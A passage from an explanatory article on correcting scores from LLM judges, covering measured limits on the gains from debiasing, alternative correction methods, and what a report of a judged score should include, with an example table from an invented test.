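In practice, the gains were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues had models grade one another on MMLU, using the judge's own answers as the key, and reanalysed GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench. The multiplier exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the multiplier a little, but not above two for a candidate stronger than the judge.

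The theorem still holds, but some later work drops one of its conditions. Constrained maximum likelihood gives up unbiasedness, and its gains so far are modest. Shared calibration uses expert grades of other models' answers, which can save more work but assumes the judge's error rates are the same across models. Another option is to sample and correct each subject separately, since a judge may be better than the candidate in some subjects. When Dorner and colleagues tried this with Claude judging GPT-4, the multiplier exceeded two in only 6 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

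### What to report

A report of a judged score needs enough detail for a reader to check the correction and repeat the grading. It should include the number of runs, because a judge may give a different verdict on a repeat run. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that for 43% of pairs, a Llama judge's probability of choosing a given answer was between 20% and 80%. If the number of runs is limited, the tester can use more of them on the answers whose scores vary most. Saha found in *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* that this gave a smaller worst-case error than grading every answer equally often.

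If J is low or the error rates differ clearly between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result. For example, a tester might report that two models are too close to separate.

The table lists what to report, with example entries from an invented test. One candidate answers 1,200 questions, the judge grades all the answers, and experts grade a random 200 of them.

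| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, reasoning setting and date, with the full prompt |
| Runs | Three gradings per answer, with the points averaged before applying the threshold |
| Rubric and threshold | 10 points, pass at 7; raw pass rates of 68% and 49% with thresholds of 6 and 8 |
| Raw score | 60% of the 1,000 answers without expert grades |
| Calibration set | 200 random answers from this candidate, of which experts passed 100 |
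| Judge's error rates | Sensitivity 0.90 (0.83 to 0.94), specificity 0.70 (0.60 to 0.78) |
| Agreement among experts | Same verdict on 184 of 200 answers before discussion, kappa 0.84 |
| Corrected score | 50% (44% to 56%), using PPI++ |
| What the interval covers | The choice of test questions and calibration answers, but not disagreement among experts |
| Second judge, from another family | Raw score 54%, corrected score 50% (45% to 55%) |

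A report that compares models should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, state whether the models share a calibration set, and give an interval for the difference between their scores.
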